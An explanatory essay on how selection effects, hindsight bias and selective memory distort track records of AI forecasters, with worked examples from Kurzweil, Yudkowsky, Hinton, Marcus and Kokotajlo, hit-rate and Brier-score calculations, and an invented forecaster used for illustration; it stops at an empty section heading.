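# Selection effects and hindsight bias in track records of AI predictions

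## How a track record of predictions is put together

A track record of predictions is a set of past forecasts with a verdict on each. Two people can compile one for the same forecaster and reach very different results. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has published forecasts about technology since 1990, is a well-known example. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 127 of the 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in a 1990s book, or 86%, as correct or "essentially correct". Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions in *futurist predictions*, a 2022 blog essay, and put his accuracy at 7%. The volunteer graders for *Assessing Kurzweil* reached a figure between the two.

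Kurzweil and Luu reached their different figures from different lists of predictions. Kurzweil took his from his own book, and Luu used a Wikipedia page that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited when he repeated the 86% figure. Unless the lists hardly overlap, the two men must also have disagreed about what it takes for a prediction to come true. Anyone who compiles a track record has to decide which predictions to include and what counts as coming true, and a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell what was decided.

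### Why people consult track records

Few people have the time or training to check the arguments about where AI is going, so they rely on someone who has. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, calls this reasonable, especially for people who don't yet know much about the subject. Past success is an obvious guide to whom to rely on. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, describes an argument outsiders often hear, that they should trust people in the AI industry because those people have been right about so much. He agrees that they correctly predicted AI would improve very fast. But he treats the claim that AI will transform the world as a separate prediction, and says he is still waiting for the growth and the job losses. If he is right to separate them, a good record on the first prediction gives only limited support to the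 second.

A record can also be a reason to defer less. Garfinkel's essay is about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks it almost certain that AI with the wrong goals will kill everyone. Garfinkel went back to older forecasts, among them one from 1999 that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and concluded that people should give Yudkowsky no more weight than anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. (Many people may not be deferring much in the first place. When 91 users of two online forums answered the survey behind *Deference on AI timelines* in October 2022, the person they most often named as their guide to when advanced AI will arrive was themselves.)

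Much of the argument over track records is between skeptics, who publicly predict slower AI progress than most people do, and optimists, who predict faster progress. These labels don't depend on whether the person welcomes the progress, so Yudkowsky was an optimist in 2001, when he expected his own small team to build an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Elon Musk made a typical optimist claim when he predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's public scorecard, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), lists it as a miss. A typical skeptic claim came from the writer Ed Zitron, who said in a November 2024 talk that the big technology companies were pushing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow, and that Meta was "kind of a dying company". In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions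 been?*, Luu points out from Meta's accounts that its revenue grew 22% in 2025. Luu also notes that people defer to Zitron, citing him as the man who has looked at the numbers.

Summaries of past AI predictions can seem to conflict more than they do because they cover different kinds of prediction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups of forecasters, himself included, against 18 months of progress and found that nearly all of them had expected too little. He mostly scored predictions of benchmark results and company revenue. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, approvingly quotes the essayist Casey Mock's verdict that the forecasts of people who warn of AI catastrophe have been "nearly without exception, wrong". Mock was complaining about forecasts of how governments and other human actors would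 behave.

### From a remark to a verdict

Making a track record takes six steps. Someone makes a statement, and someone remembers it or finds it later. A compiler then picks it for the record, turns it into a claim that evidence can settle, grades it, and combines the grade with others into a score. People then compare that score with somebody else's. Often one person does everything after the first step.

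In an invented example, a software executive named Mara Lind says on a podcast in June 2023, "In two years AI will be answering most customer service calls." Two years later in this example, an AI voice picks up 54% of service calls to large American companies and handles 30% of them entirely without a human. Taken literally, her prediction was correct.

Lind's prediction counts as a hit because she said "answering". Had she said "handling", the 30% figure would apply and the prediction would be a miss, though she probably had the same future in mind either way. People on podcasts don't choose their verbs expecting to be graded. Had she said that AI "may" answer most calls, nobody could grade the prediction, because a claim that something "may" happen is true whether or not it happens. Luu left many statements in a book by the physicist Michio Kaku unscored for this reason. Lind also gave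 no hint of how sure she was. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review of forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, found that forecasters often left out their degree of confidence, and otherwise tended to use words such as "possibly" and "likely", which mean very different things to different people.

Next, someone has to find the remark. A blogger checking Lind's record might work from a transcript. Or he might rely on his memory of the episode, or on a listener's post about it, and record the prediction as "Lind said AI would replace call centers by 2025". Call centers still exist, so that version counts as a miss.

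Lind has said many other things, and the blogger will not use all of them. Suppose that in January 2023 she told a trade fair that AI would be answering most calls by the end of 2024, and that the share on that date was 45%. If he uses the trade fair prediction and leaves out the podcast, her record shows a miss instead of a hit, even though he quotes her accurately. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by how cases got into the sample. Muehlhauser found it throughout the debate on long-range forecasting, where writers who think it feasible list a few old forecasts that look prescient and writers who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly.

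The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lets visitors filter entries by status as "Closed (falsified)" or "Open", with no category for predictions that came true. This selection is clear from the site's name. Garfinkel was equally open about his own, heading his list of Yudkowsky's forecasts "some cherry-picked examples" and adding that a fuller survey would surely leave a better impression. Kurzweil accuses his critics of selecting examples without saying so. He says one of them listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and left out almost all the rest.

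The choice of people matters as much as the choice of statements. Luu tried to keep his own taste out of the selection by taking names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. All of them turned out to have poor records. He wanted some good forecasters for contrast, so he added a few from memory, and warned that this could introduce quite a few biases.

After choosing the podcast remark, the blogger has to write resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether a prediction came true. "Most" can safely mean more than half, but Lind didn't say which companies' calls she meant. If he counts only calls to American companies with more than 1,000 employees, the figure is 54% and she is right. If he counts calls to all American companies, the figure drops to 41% and she is wrong.

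Real forecasts are often so ambiguous that whether or when they came true depends on how a term is read. Muehlhauser quotes one from 1964, that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Something like the internet was growing from the late 1960s on, so the forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Kurzweil's prediction that "most portable computers will not have keyboards" has the same problem. One critic marked it false, but Kurzweil marks it true because he counts phones, tablets, music players and cameras as portable computers. The original passage partly supports him, since it describes devices that make phone calls, access the Web and give directions, although a camera of 2009 did few of those things.

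Grading comes next and takes judgment even when the criteria are good. The blogger may find that a trade association's survey gives 54% while a phone company's logs, covering the same firms, give 48%, so the verdict depends on which source he trusts. A study that Muehlhauser commissioned had this problem even with a simple population forecast, made in 1967, that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The researchers found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted from age 15, and had to guess.

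Graders also have to decide how to count predictions that come true late. Kurzweil calls 12 of his predictions "essentially correct" even though they had not come true by the end of 2009. He expected them to come true within a few years, and argues that this is good enough because his book made forecasts by decade. A stricter grader would count them as misses.

The grader also knows how things turned out, which can affect his judgment. Hindsight bias, which psychologists have studied in experiments since the 1970s, is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. Suppose the blogger grades Lind's forecast in 2026, when an AI voice greets him every time he phones his bank. Her forecast may now seem obvious to him, and with one source on each side of 50%, he may see no reason to give her the benefit of the doubt.

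### From verdicts to a score

The simplest summary is the hit rate, which is the number of hits divided by the number of graded predictions. Say Lind has ten graded predictions: five clear hits, four clear misses, and the remark about calls, which the blogger marked "partial" because he could not decide between his two sources. Her hit rate is 60% if the partial counts as a hit, 55% if it counts as half a hit, and 50% if it counts as a miss.

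Published scores also depend on how predictions are graded. Kurzweil counts 115 of his predictions, or 78%, as entirely correct, and reaches 86% by adding the 12 that came true late. Luu scores Kaku at 3%, or arguably 6% if one half-credit prediction gets full credit.

A hit rate can also change as open predictions settle, even if no earlier verdict is revised. In early September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger listed eleven forecasts. Five had settled, with one hit and four misses, for a hit rate of 20%. Three of the six still open were "on track". If those three come true before any others settle, the rate will rise to four out of eight, or 50%.

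Hit rates are hard to compare between people because people choose what to predict. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100% and the programmer Steve Yegge 50%, but this doesn't mean Caplan is twice as good at forecasting. Luu explains that Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions, often by taking the other side of somebody else's bad bet, while Yegge was trying to predict where the software industry was heading. Muehlhauser gives the extreme example that anyone can accumulate correct forecasts by predicting that the world's population in ten years will exceed five billion.

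A hit rate should be compared with the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen in a given period. If the best score on some AI test has risen in nine of the last ten quarters, someone who knows nothing about AI can expect to be right about 90% of the time by predicting a rise every quarter, so a 90% hit rate on that question is not evidence of skill.

The hit rate also ignores confidence. Muehlhauser notes that we would think very differently of a forecaster who is right half the time if he had claimed to be 90% sure than if he had claimed to be 50% sure. When forecasters do attach probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

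$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $f_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose Lind had put 80% on her forecast about calls, which came true, and 60% on a second forecast, that AI would be drafting most of her company's contracts by the same date, which did not. The gaps are 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. Their squares are 0.04 and 0.36, and the average is 0.20. If she had put 95% on the contracts forecast, the second square would be about 0.90 and her score 0.47. Her hit rate is one out of two in both cases, so only the Brier score penalizes her for overconfidence.

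But it doesn't protect against choices made in the earlier steps. If Lind's forecast on the contracts is 60% again, and the blogger counts small companies when he grades her forecast about calls, the forecast about calls becomes a miss. Its squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.64, and Lind's score goes from 0.20 to 0.50, twice as bad as the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% to both.

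## Which predictions people remember

Most people judge a forecaster by recalling a few predictions and noticing how many came true, without compiling a list. Even someone who wants a full list often starts with the predictions they remember. If they remember misses more easily than hits, or the reverse, the record will be biased before they grade anything.

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes the availability heuristic, a shortcut in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to recall, but other factors also affect recall. In one of the paper's experiments, people listened to a list of names, for instance 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and most then judged that the list had more women.

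Talk can have the same effect as fame. *Availability*, an essay on the heuristic from Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study whose participants thought homicide killed more people than suicide, although suicide was twice as common. One likely reason is that people talk more about murders, just as they talk more about some predictions than others.

### Events that people notice only one way

Someone who believes it always rains after they wash the car thinks of that belief when it rains and counts the rain as evidence. When it stays dry, nothing reminds them of the belief, so they don't count the dry days against it. A gambler who bets on a football match, by contrast, knows when the result is due and is as likely to notice a loss as a win.

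Madey and Gilovich (1993), in *Effect of Temporal Focus on the Recall of Expectancy-Consistent and Expectancy-Inconsistent Information*, call an event like the rain one-sided and an event like the match two-sided. They argued that much of what people remember depends on whether they know when to look for the outcome. To test this, they showed people a diary, supposedly a student's, with her dreams on one side and the events of her days on the other. In one entry she had "an ominous dream of terrible failure". Some readers then learned that a man she asked out had refused, and others that he had said yes. After a short distracting task, the readers wrote down every dream they could remember and the event that went with it.

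*Psychological factors in precognitive dream experiences* (Watt, Ashley and colleagues, 2014) reports that people remembered two or three times as many of the dreams that had come true as of those that had not. Across four experiments, Madey and Gilovich found that people also remembered events that fitted a prophecy better than events that didn't, if they didn't know when an event was likely to happen. People who did know remembered the two kinds more evenly. The fourth experiment suggested that this may be because people with no particular time to watch for spent longer thinking about the events that fitted, while those who had one spent about as long on either kind.

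Watt and colleagues repeated the diary test with 85 people, most of them students. The diary had eight dreams, four of which came true. On average, readers remembered 2.09 of those four and only 0.86 of the other four. Someone going by memory would therefore think about 71% of the dreams had come true, when only half had. Readers who believed in the paranormal showed no more of this bias than readers who didn't, so wanting the predictions to be right doesn't fully explain it.

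A written record makes a large difference to how often people seem to have foreseen events. Watt and colleagues (2014) cite surveys in which about a third of people report having foreseen something. They also describe a 1933 study in which Besterman had people write down their dreams on waking and post them to him before anything could confirm them. Of the 265 dreams in his first series, two looked even moderately prophetic. Caroline Watt recommends keeping a dream diary for this reason, and notes that it makes people more aware of the many dreams that do not come true (Watt, 2015).

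### How much recall can distort a hit rate

The size of the distortion is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the forecaster's true hit rate, $h$ the chance that someone recalls a given hit, and $m$ the chance that he recalls a given miss. The hit rate among the predictions he recalls is

$$\text{apparent hit rate} = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,m}$$

Suppose a forecaster made 100 predictions and 60 came true. A listener who remembers 10% of the hits and 40% of the misses remembers 6 hits and 16 misses, so the forecaster seems to have been right 27% of the time. If the listener instead remembers 40% of the hits and 10% of the misses, that is 24 hits and 4 misses, and the same forecaster seems to have been right 86% of the time.

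Only the ratio of $h$ to $m$ matters, which is clearer if the formula is written as odds:

$$\frac{\text{apparent hits}}{\text{apparent misses}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{h}{m}$$

A listener who remembers twice as many hits and twice as many misses therefore gets the same wrong figure, and will probably be more confident in it. In the diary experiment, $h/m$ was about 2.4, which would make a true hit rate of 60% look like 78%.

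Selective recall can also make the less accurate of two forecasters seem more accurate. Suppose a second forecaster was right only 40% of the time, but people are four times as likely to remember one of her hits as one of her misses. She seems to be right 73% of the time, while the forecaster who was right 60% of the time seems to be right only 27% of the time to listeners who mostly remember his misses.

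### A psychic's hits and a scientist's misses

Jeane Dixon was an American astrologer who became famous for one prediction. In 1956 a magazine reported her prediction that a Democrat would win the 1960 presidential election and die in office, though not necessarily in his first term. John F. Kennedy won and was assassinated in 1963. Far fewer people remember that she also said Richard Nixon would win that election, that a world war would start in 1958, and that the Soviet Union would be first to land a man on the moon. The mathematician John Allen Paulos used the name "Jeane Dixon effect" for this habit of publicizing a few hits and forgetting a larger number of misses.

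Dixon's Kennedy prediction had no exact date, so most people had no reason to think of it until the shooting. That makes it one-sided in Madey and Gilovich's sense. But giving a date doesn't always make people remember a failed prediction. The Center for Inquiry (1997), an American organization that examines paranormal claims, published an article on psychics whose forecasts did have dates. Beverly Jaegers said that almost all cancers would be arrested between 1984 and 1986. Francie Steiger said that by 1993 a metal that springs back into shape would have ended car repairs. Both were wrong, but hardly anyone was waiting to check their forecasts.

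People tend to remember a psychic's correct predictions, but in AI the pattern often looks reversed. People quote confident predictions that failed, sometimes for decades, and seem to pay less attention to the ones that came true. This may be because people remember what surprises them, and they are surprised when a psychic is right or a famous scientist is wrong.

*Shape of U* (Quent, Greve and Henson, 2022) found, across four experiments with 137 adults, that people remembered the locations of objects better when those locations were very expected or very unexpected than when they were in between. People spent 45 seconds in a virtual kitchen with 20 objects. A kettle, for example, might be on the counter, on the table or on top of a trash can. The researchers then removed the objects and asked people to put them back. The pattern held even when people chose among three places that were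 about equally likely for the object, so guessing the obvious spot could not explain it.

Quent and colleagues think this U-shape may explain why earlier studies disagreed. A study that compares only two levels of expectedness can find a memory advantage for either one, depending on where they fall on the curve. *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory* (Yacoby et al., 2026) describes the theory that predicts the curve, in which one brain system stores what fits existing knowledge and another stores what clashes with it. The curve can explain almost any memory of a forecast unless someone measured beforehand what people expected. If people remember both the expected and the unexpected, a remembered hit and a remembered miss both fit.

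Experiments on people's own predictions weakly suggest the opposite. Udeogu, Frankenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting and remembering the behaviors of social targets*, taught 32 students what various strangers were like, had them predict how each would behave, and then told them what the strangers did. When later asked which of two behaviors had occurred, the students were right 72% of the time if the behavior fitted the stranger's character and 62% if it didn't. Patel, McCurdy and colleagues (2022), in *The reciprocal relationship between episodic memory and future thinking*, ran a similar test on 23 students, who were right 89% and 69% of the time, respectively.

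With two options on the screen, though, a student who has forgotten can pick the behavior that sounds like that person. Udeogu and colleagues thought this unlikely because they had trained the students carefully. But when Patel and colleagues asked students to write down the behaviors from memory, they found no significant difference. When people in the first kitchen experiment got an object's place wrong, they also tended to put it somewhere sensible. Similarly, a reader who can't remember how a forecaster's prediction turned out may assume that it went the way he would expect from that forecaster.

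Both student experiments tested memory within the same session, while people recall AI forecasts years later. Udeogu and colleagues say a longer delay might have changed their result, and cite pooled analyses of other studies in which people generally remembered surprising facts about a person better than unsurprising ones.

### Who keeps a prediction alive

Partisanship may explain less than one might think about which AI predictions people remember. *Do Attitudes Affect Memory?* combined the existing studies and found only inconsistent evidence that people better remember information they agree with. People often study an unwelcome claim closely, perhaps to find something wrong with it, and then remember it fairly well.

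What people choose to repeat may matter more. In an economics experiment, Conlon had participants talk about either three successful classes or three unsuccessful ones. Although he told them how he had picked the topics, the conversations still had large effects on what they recalled a week later. *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories* (2000) found that people who retold a story with a slant later remembered it with that slant, even when their retelling contained very few details. So a skeptic who often brings up an optimist's worst prediction will probably remember it better each time, as will an optimist who keeps bringing up a skeptic's.

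Which predictions people remember seems to depend on who repeats them. A forecaster's admirers repeat the hits, and if nobody else is paying attention, people will mostly remember those, as they did with the psychic Jeane Dixon. Active opponents benefit from repeating the misses. AI skeptics and AI optimists both have many opponents, so people should remember their misses longer than they remember those of psychics.

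Wording also affects which predictions people remember. A short, absolute claim is easy to repeat, and its failure is easy to see, while a correct prediction spread over several careful paragraphs is hard to quote.

A known date mostly makes recall of hits and misses more even, because it gives people a moment to notice either one. So if people remember AI forecasters' misses better than their hits, dates alone can't explain the difference, and the forecasters' opponents or the wording of the predictions must also contribute.

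### Four forecasters

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work a man can do. They were nowhere near that by 1985, and in 2026 they still can't do much of the manual work that people do. This failed prediction is easy to remember because Simon was eminent (he later won the Nobel prize in economics), he set a clear deadline, and his claim covered "any work", so partial success would not have made it true.

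Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped lead to today's AI, made a similar mistake at a conference in Toronto in October 2016. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. He said people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. Five years later, hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been talking only about analyzing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The ten years end in October 2026, and whether he was right will depend on what "better" means: better at reading scans, or at the whole job.

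At the start of 2025, Marcus, a prominent skeptic, predicted that AI would replace few if any radiologists that year, "contra Hinton's infamous 2016 prediction". He didn't say what Hinton had predicted, evidently because he assumed readers knew. Hinton's forecast was about how well software would perform, but someone who knew only Marcus's line would think it was about how many radiologists would lose their jobs. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists does imply, though, that they would not be needed.

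In 2022 Marcus wrote an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and optimists still quote the title against him when a new model improves on the last one. Marcus himself lists the idea among those that held up, and says it became widespread.

People seem much less likely to quote his forecasts about hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring no robust solution to them, and at the start of 2025 he said with "high confidence" that they would continue through that year. Both predictions came true. OpenAI said in September 2025 that GPT-5, then its newest model, still hallucinated, though less than earlier models. No single event confirms a prediction that a problem will persist, so people outside his readership had little reason to check at the end of the year.

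On the optimists' side, the usual example of an overlooked hit is "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of AI that Daniel Kokotajlo, later a researcher at OpenAI, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2021. For 2022 Kokotajlo described chatbots that were fun to talk to but erratic, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. For 2023 he described enormous hype and models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, which was close. For 2025 he expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate with each other, but Meta's Cicero already ranked among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. For 2026 he expected AI assistants to finally fulfill their promise, which fits the year so far reasonably well.

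### Are the hits really quiet?

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay may have been obscure in 2022, but it became better known in April 2025, when he and several co-writers published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the coming years, and cited the essay as a reason to take the scenario seriously. They named four things he had foreseen, including restrictions on exporting AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, and briefly acknowledged that he had got many things wrong. A reader who knows the essay only from *AI 2027* will remember four correct predictions and no particular wrong one, much as happened with Dixon.

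Any list of forgotten hits also has a problem, because whoever writes it must have remembered them. Writers cite Simon and Hinton as examples of failed AI predictions because those failures come to mind, so the impression that the field mostly remembers its misses could itself come from the availability heuristic.

A researcher could measure this by grading every forecast from a fixed source, such as a year of one conference's talks. The next step would be to ask a sample of people who follow AI which forecasts they recognize, or to count how often later articles mention each one. The share of hits that people recognize would give an estimate of $h$, and the share of misses an estimate of $m$. Until someone does this, the 10% and 40% used above are only illustrative, and so is the claim that they apply to AI.

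Hinton may be an exception to these patterns. He insisted for decades that neural networks would work, when most of his colleagues had given up on them, and he was right. People mention that at least as often as his prediction about radiologists, and it's much of the reason his audience in Toronto took him seriously.

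## How the predictions in a record are chosen

Instead of relying on memory, a compiler can pick examples to make a point, take forecasters from somebody else's list, collect every prediction in a body of text, or start with people who are famous for having been right. Collecting every prediction comes closest to measuring how often someone is right. The other methods can be useful, but a hit rate based on them can be badly wrong.

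### Examples picked to make a point

Yudkowsky alarmed many readers in April 2022 with "Death with Dignity", an essay in which he treated human extinction from AI as close to certain. Garfinkel thought it contained no substantial new arguments, and took the reaction as a sign that people were relying on Yudkowsky's judgment. He worried especially about newcomers, who had heard of Yudkowsky's achievements but not of his mistakes. In response, he posted *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* on a forum for effective altruists that June.

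Garfinkel gave six examples, including the failed forecasts about nanotechnology and about Yudkowsky's own team building an advanced AI. A third came from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky expected a small team with little computing power to have a few deep insights and write an AI that could improve itself and soon take over the world. Garfinkel argued that the following decade counted against this, because progress had depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. Two more examples accused Yudkowsky of treating arguments about AI risk as stronger than they were. The last was that Yudkowsky had not publicly taken account of these mistakes.

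Garfinkel described only the first two as fairly clear-cut. He called the next three "somewhat disputable", and one commenter did dispute them, saying that he still expected AI progress to be sudden and still found the arguments strong. A reader who agrees with that commenter is left with two failed predictions, both from when Yudkowsky was about 20, a period whose work he has since disowned. Another commenter wanted to add Yudkowsky's great confidence in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Someone else objected that this didn't belong in a track record because nothing had happened since to settle the question. Garfinkel had no rule for what went on the list, so commenters couldn't use one to settle these disagreements.

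Garfinkel also shared the post on the forum LessWrong, in *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, where he recommended a "useful critical comment" by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. A reader there asked why he hadn't chosen the examples fairly if he knew he had cherry-picked them. Garfinkel later explained that he hadn't wanted to spend the time on a thorough accounting.

He also defended cherry-picking in this case. He thinks it is normally bad, even when the writer admits to it, but fair when the person being discussed is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successful predictions. In his view, the post supplied the negative side of a record whose positive side readers already knew.

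Someone who has heard only about Yudkowsky's successes will probably have a more accurate picture after reading about some of his failures. But they still can't work out a hit rate, because they don't know how many successes and failures the two accounts left out. Someone who reads Garfinkel's post first has heard only about the failures.

One commenter claimed he could write a more damaging post of this kind about any other central figure in effective altruism. To show how little old opinions can mean, he listed some of his own from high school, such as the belief that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast was different, because most young people don't found an organization and spend years acting on a prediction that everyone will soon die.

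That is a good reason to count the nanotechnology forecast, but it doesn't answer the claim about other people. To answer it, Garfinkel would have had to search other writers' old work just as hard. He did come across one failure on the other side of the 2008 debate, which was Hanson's praise for Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing down facts and rules by hand. Garfinkel calls Cyc a clear dead end.

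A critic can easily find failures if a forecaster has made enough predictions. A forecaster who published 300 predictions and got 90% of them right has 30 failures to choose from, while one who published ten and got 40% right has only six. A critic could write a post listing six failed predictions for either one, and the two posts would look the same.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a related objection in the comments. He thought that most people who couldn't be the subject of such a post had never made any big claims, so picking out failures rewards people for keeping quiet. He wanted people to give Yudkowsky's ideas a lot of weight while allowing for his overconfidence. Garfinkel replied that he was writing about whether Yudkowsky gives reliable probabilities, which is a different question from whether he is an unusually original thinker. A list of failures chosen by a critic is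 weak evidence on either question, though it can show that a forecaster has sometimes been badly overconfident.

After the discussion, Garfinkel agreed with part of the criticism and wrote that the post had not done enough to support its main claim, about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky. He also regretted not explaining how he had found the examples. Some years earlier he had read many old papers and mailing lists and formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. For the post, he used the examples that came to mind first. He had planned to present them as the main beliefs behind each stage, but dropped this when he realized they were quite possibly a biased sample and he might think of better predictions if he reflected for longer.

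### People taken from somebody else's list

A compiler can avoid choosing forecasters to suit his argument by using a list someone else made. For this reason, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of futurists. He wanted to know how far to trust people who predict what problems humanity will face in 10 to 50 years. Few people now making such predictions have done so long enough to have a track record, so he looked at earlier forecasters to see which methods had worked.

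An outside list has its own biases. Wikipedia's editors list well-known futurists, and saying startling things helps a futurist become well known. People who make careful forecasts inside a company or a government department are mostly missing from the list, so the listed futurists' poor results don't imply that forecasters in general do badly.

The list also gave Luu only names, so he had to find the predictions himself. He judged the designer Buckminster Fuller, for example, mainly on one interview. He could give a percentage score to only three of the eight futurists he summarized. The others' predictions were too vague, too far in the future or too few to grade. Vague futurists therefore avoided the bad scores that more specific ones received.

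The better forecasters Luu added from memory were Steve Yegge, Bryan Caplan, and Bill Gates together with other early leaders of Microsoft. He concluded that the accurate forecasters knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes, while the poor ones applied a few big ideas to everything.

Luu chose the futurists without regard to how accurate they were, but he chose the others because he remembered them as accurate. He would probably not have thought of an engineer who knew the software industry as well as Yegge but was wrong about where it was going. To find out whether deep knowledge makes people more accurate, he would need to include knowledgeable people who were wrong. For example, he could have graded all the predictions about software that engineers at a few large companies published in 2004.

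Luu acknowledged this, but he has one good reason to believe his conclusion. He avoided reading other people's work on forecasting methods until he had written almost all of the essay. When he then read *Superforecasting*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, he mostly agreed with it about what works. Tetlock had recruited thousands of volunteers and collected their forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, so his evidence doesn't depend on whom Luu happened to remember.

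### Every prediction in a body of text

The economist Tyler Cowen asked how well past thinkers had predicted the future, and warned against looking only at those who are famous for getting some big things right. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, took up the question. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and people had told him that nobody can predict that far ahead.

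Karnofsky wanted people who had put some thought into predicting something like advances in AI and were not famous for having been right. He remembered that people talk about the "Big Three" of science fiction and looked up their names, which were Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three were famous because readers enjoyed their stories. He then asked Arb Research, a small research company, to grade the predictions they had made outside their fiction.

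He searched briefly for their predictions beforehand, to see whether they were the kind he needed. He also says he hasn't done the same exercise with anyone else and discarded the results. That matters because someone who tried several groups and published only the one that did best would be cherry-picking, even if he graded each group perfectly.

Arb collected 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. Its staff searched the files for word patterns that suggest a prediction, also read through them by hand, and had contractors score the hundreds of predictions they found. The project took about eight weeks. Arb published its data and offered readers $5 for each entry they got it to correct.

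Karnofsky looked at predictions for at least 30 years ahead, which was nearly all of them. Asimov got about half right, Clarke got a similar share, and Heinlein got closer to 35%. Karnofsky also considered how difficult Arb had judged each prediction to be, and concluded that the three were mediocre as a group but not hopeless.

A body of text like this is called a sampling frame. Its advantage is that whoever compiles the record has to count the dull and embarrassing predictions along with the good ones. If the blogger in the invented example had committed in advance to grading everything Mara Lind said in public in 2023, he would have counted both her podcast remark and her trade fair remark.

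The method still leaves room for bias. Arb had only the third of the nonfiction that was available digitally. If publishers are more likely to digitize a writer's better-known work, and that work contains better predictions, the hit rates are too high. For instance, if Asimov got 50% right in the files Arb had and 40% in the other two thirds, and made predictions at the same rate throughout, his overall hit rate would be about 43%. Word searches can also miss unusually phrased predictions, though Arb's reading by hand should have caught some of them.

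Karnofsky wanted to know whether it is worth trying to predict the distant future, and a negative answer would have been awkward for him. He could have been too generous in calling a 50% hit rate good. But a skeptic can go through the same list of predictions, check Arb's grading, and reach their own conclusion. Nobody can do that with Garfinkel's examples, because he never listed the predictions he left out.

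Even a full sample of three writers' predictions is weak evidence about anyone else's. Karnofsky thought it unfair to compare the three with today's forecasters of AI, because he had the impression that they mostly guessed without much effort, while people who forecast AI now weigh evidence and arguments.

### People who are famous for being right

The remaining method, which Cowen warned about, is probably the most common. When someone's surprising prediction comes true, people start asking them what will happen next. Hinton gained listeners this way through his early support for neural networks, and Kokotajlo through his 2021 essay.

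If 1,000 people each answer five yes-or-no questions about the future by tossing a coin, about 31 of them will get all five right, because each has a one in 32 chance of doing so. If journalists interview only those 31, viewers will think they are watching experts, even though about half of the 31 will get the next question wrong.

This is selection on success, which means choosing people because their predictions came true and then using the same predictions as evidence of their skill. The perfect scores are real, but the viewers don't know about the other 969 people. If only one person had answered the five questions, and the viewers had chosen her beforehand, a perfect score would be much better evidence that she knew something.

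Some of the successful people may still have skill. Say that 20 of the 1,000 know the subject and get 80% of such questions right, while the other 980 guess. About 7 of the skilled people and 31 of the guessers will get all five right. A perfect score therefore raises the chance that someone is skilled from 2% to about 18%, but most people with perfect scores are still guessers. On the next question, the people with perfect scores will be right about 55% of the time.

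An AI forecaster's predictions are also rarely independent of one another. Someone who thinks AI will progress quickly will tend to predict that a test score will rise, that a company's revenue will grow and that a new model will beat the old one. Suppose half of 1,000 forecasters answer five such questions by assuming fast progress, and the other half by assuming slow progress. If progress turns out to be fast, 500 people will have a perfect record of five predictions because they were right about the pace of progress.

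The simplest remedy is to leave out the prediction that made the person famous and grade the rest. For Hinton, that means leaving out his prediction about neural networks and grading everything else, including his forecast about radiologists. For Kokotajlo, it means grading what he has predicted since his 2021 essay. Grading every line of the essay wouldn't be enough, because other people also wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers went back to Kokotajlo's essay after much of it had come true.

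### When an extreme forecast comes true

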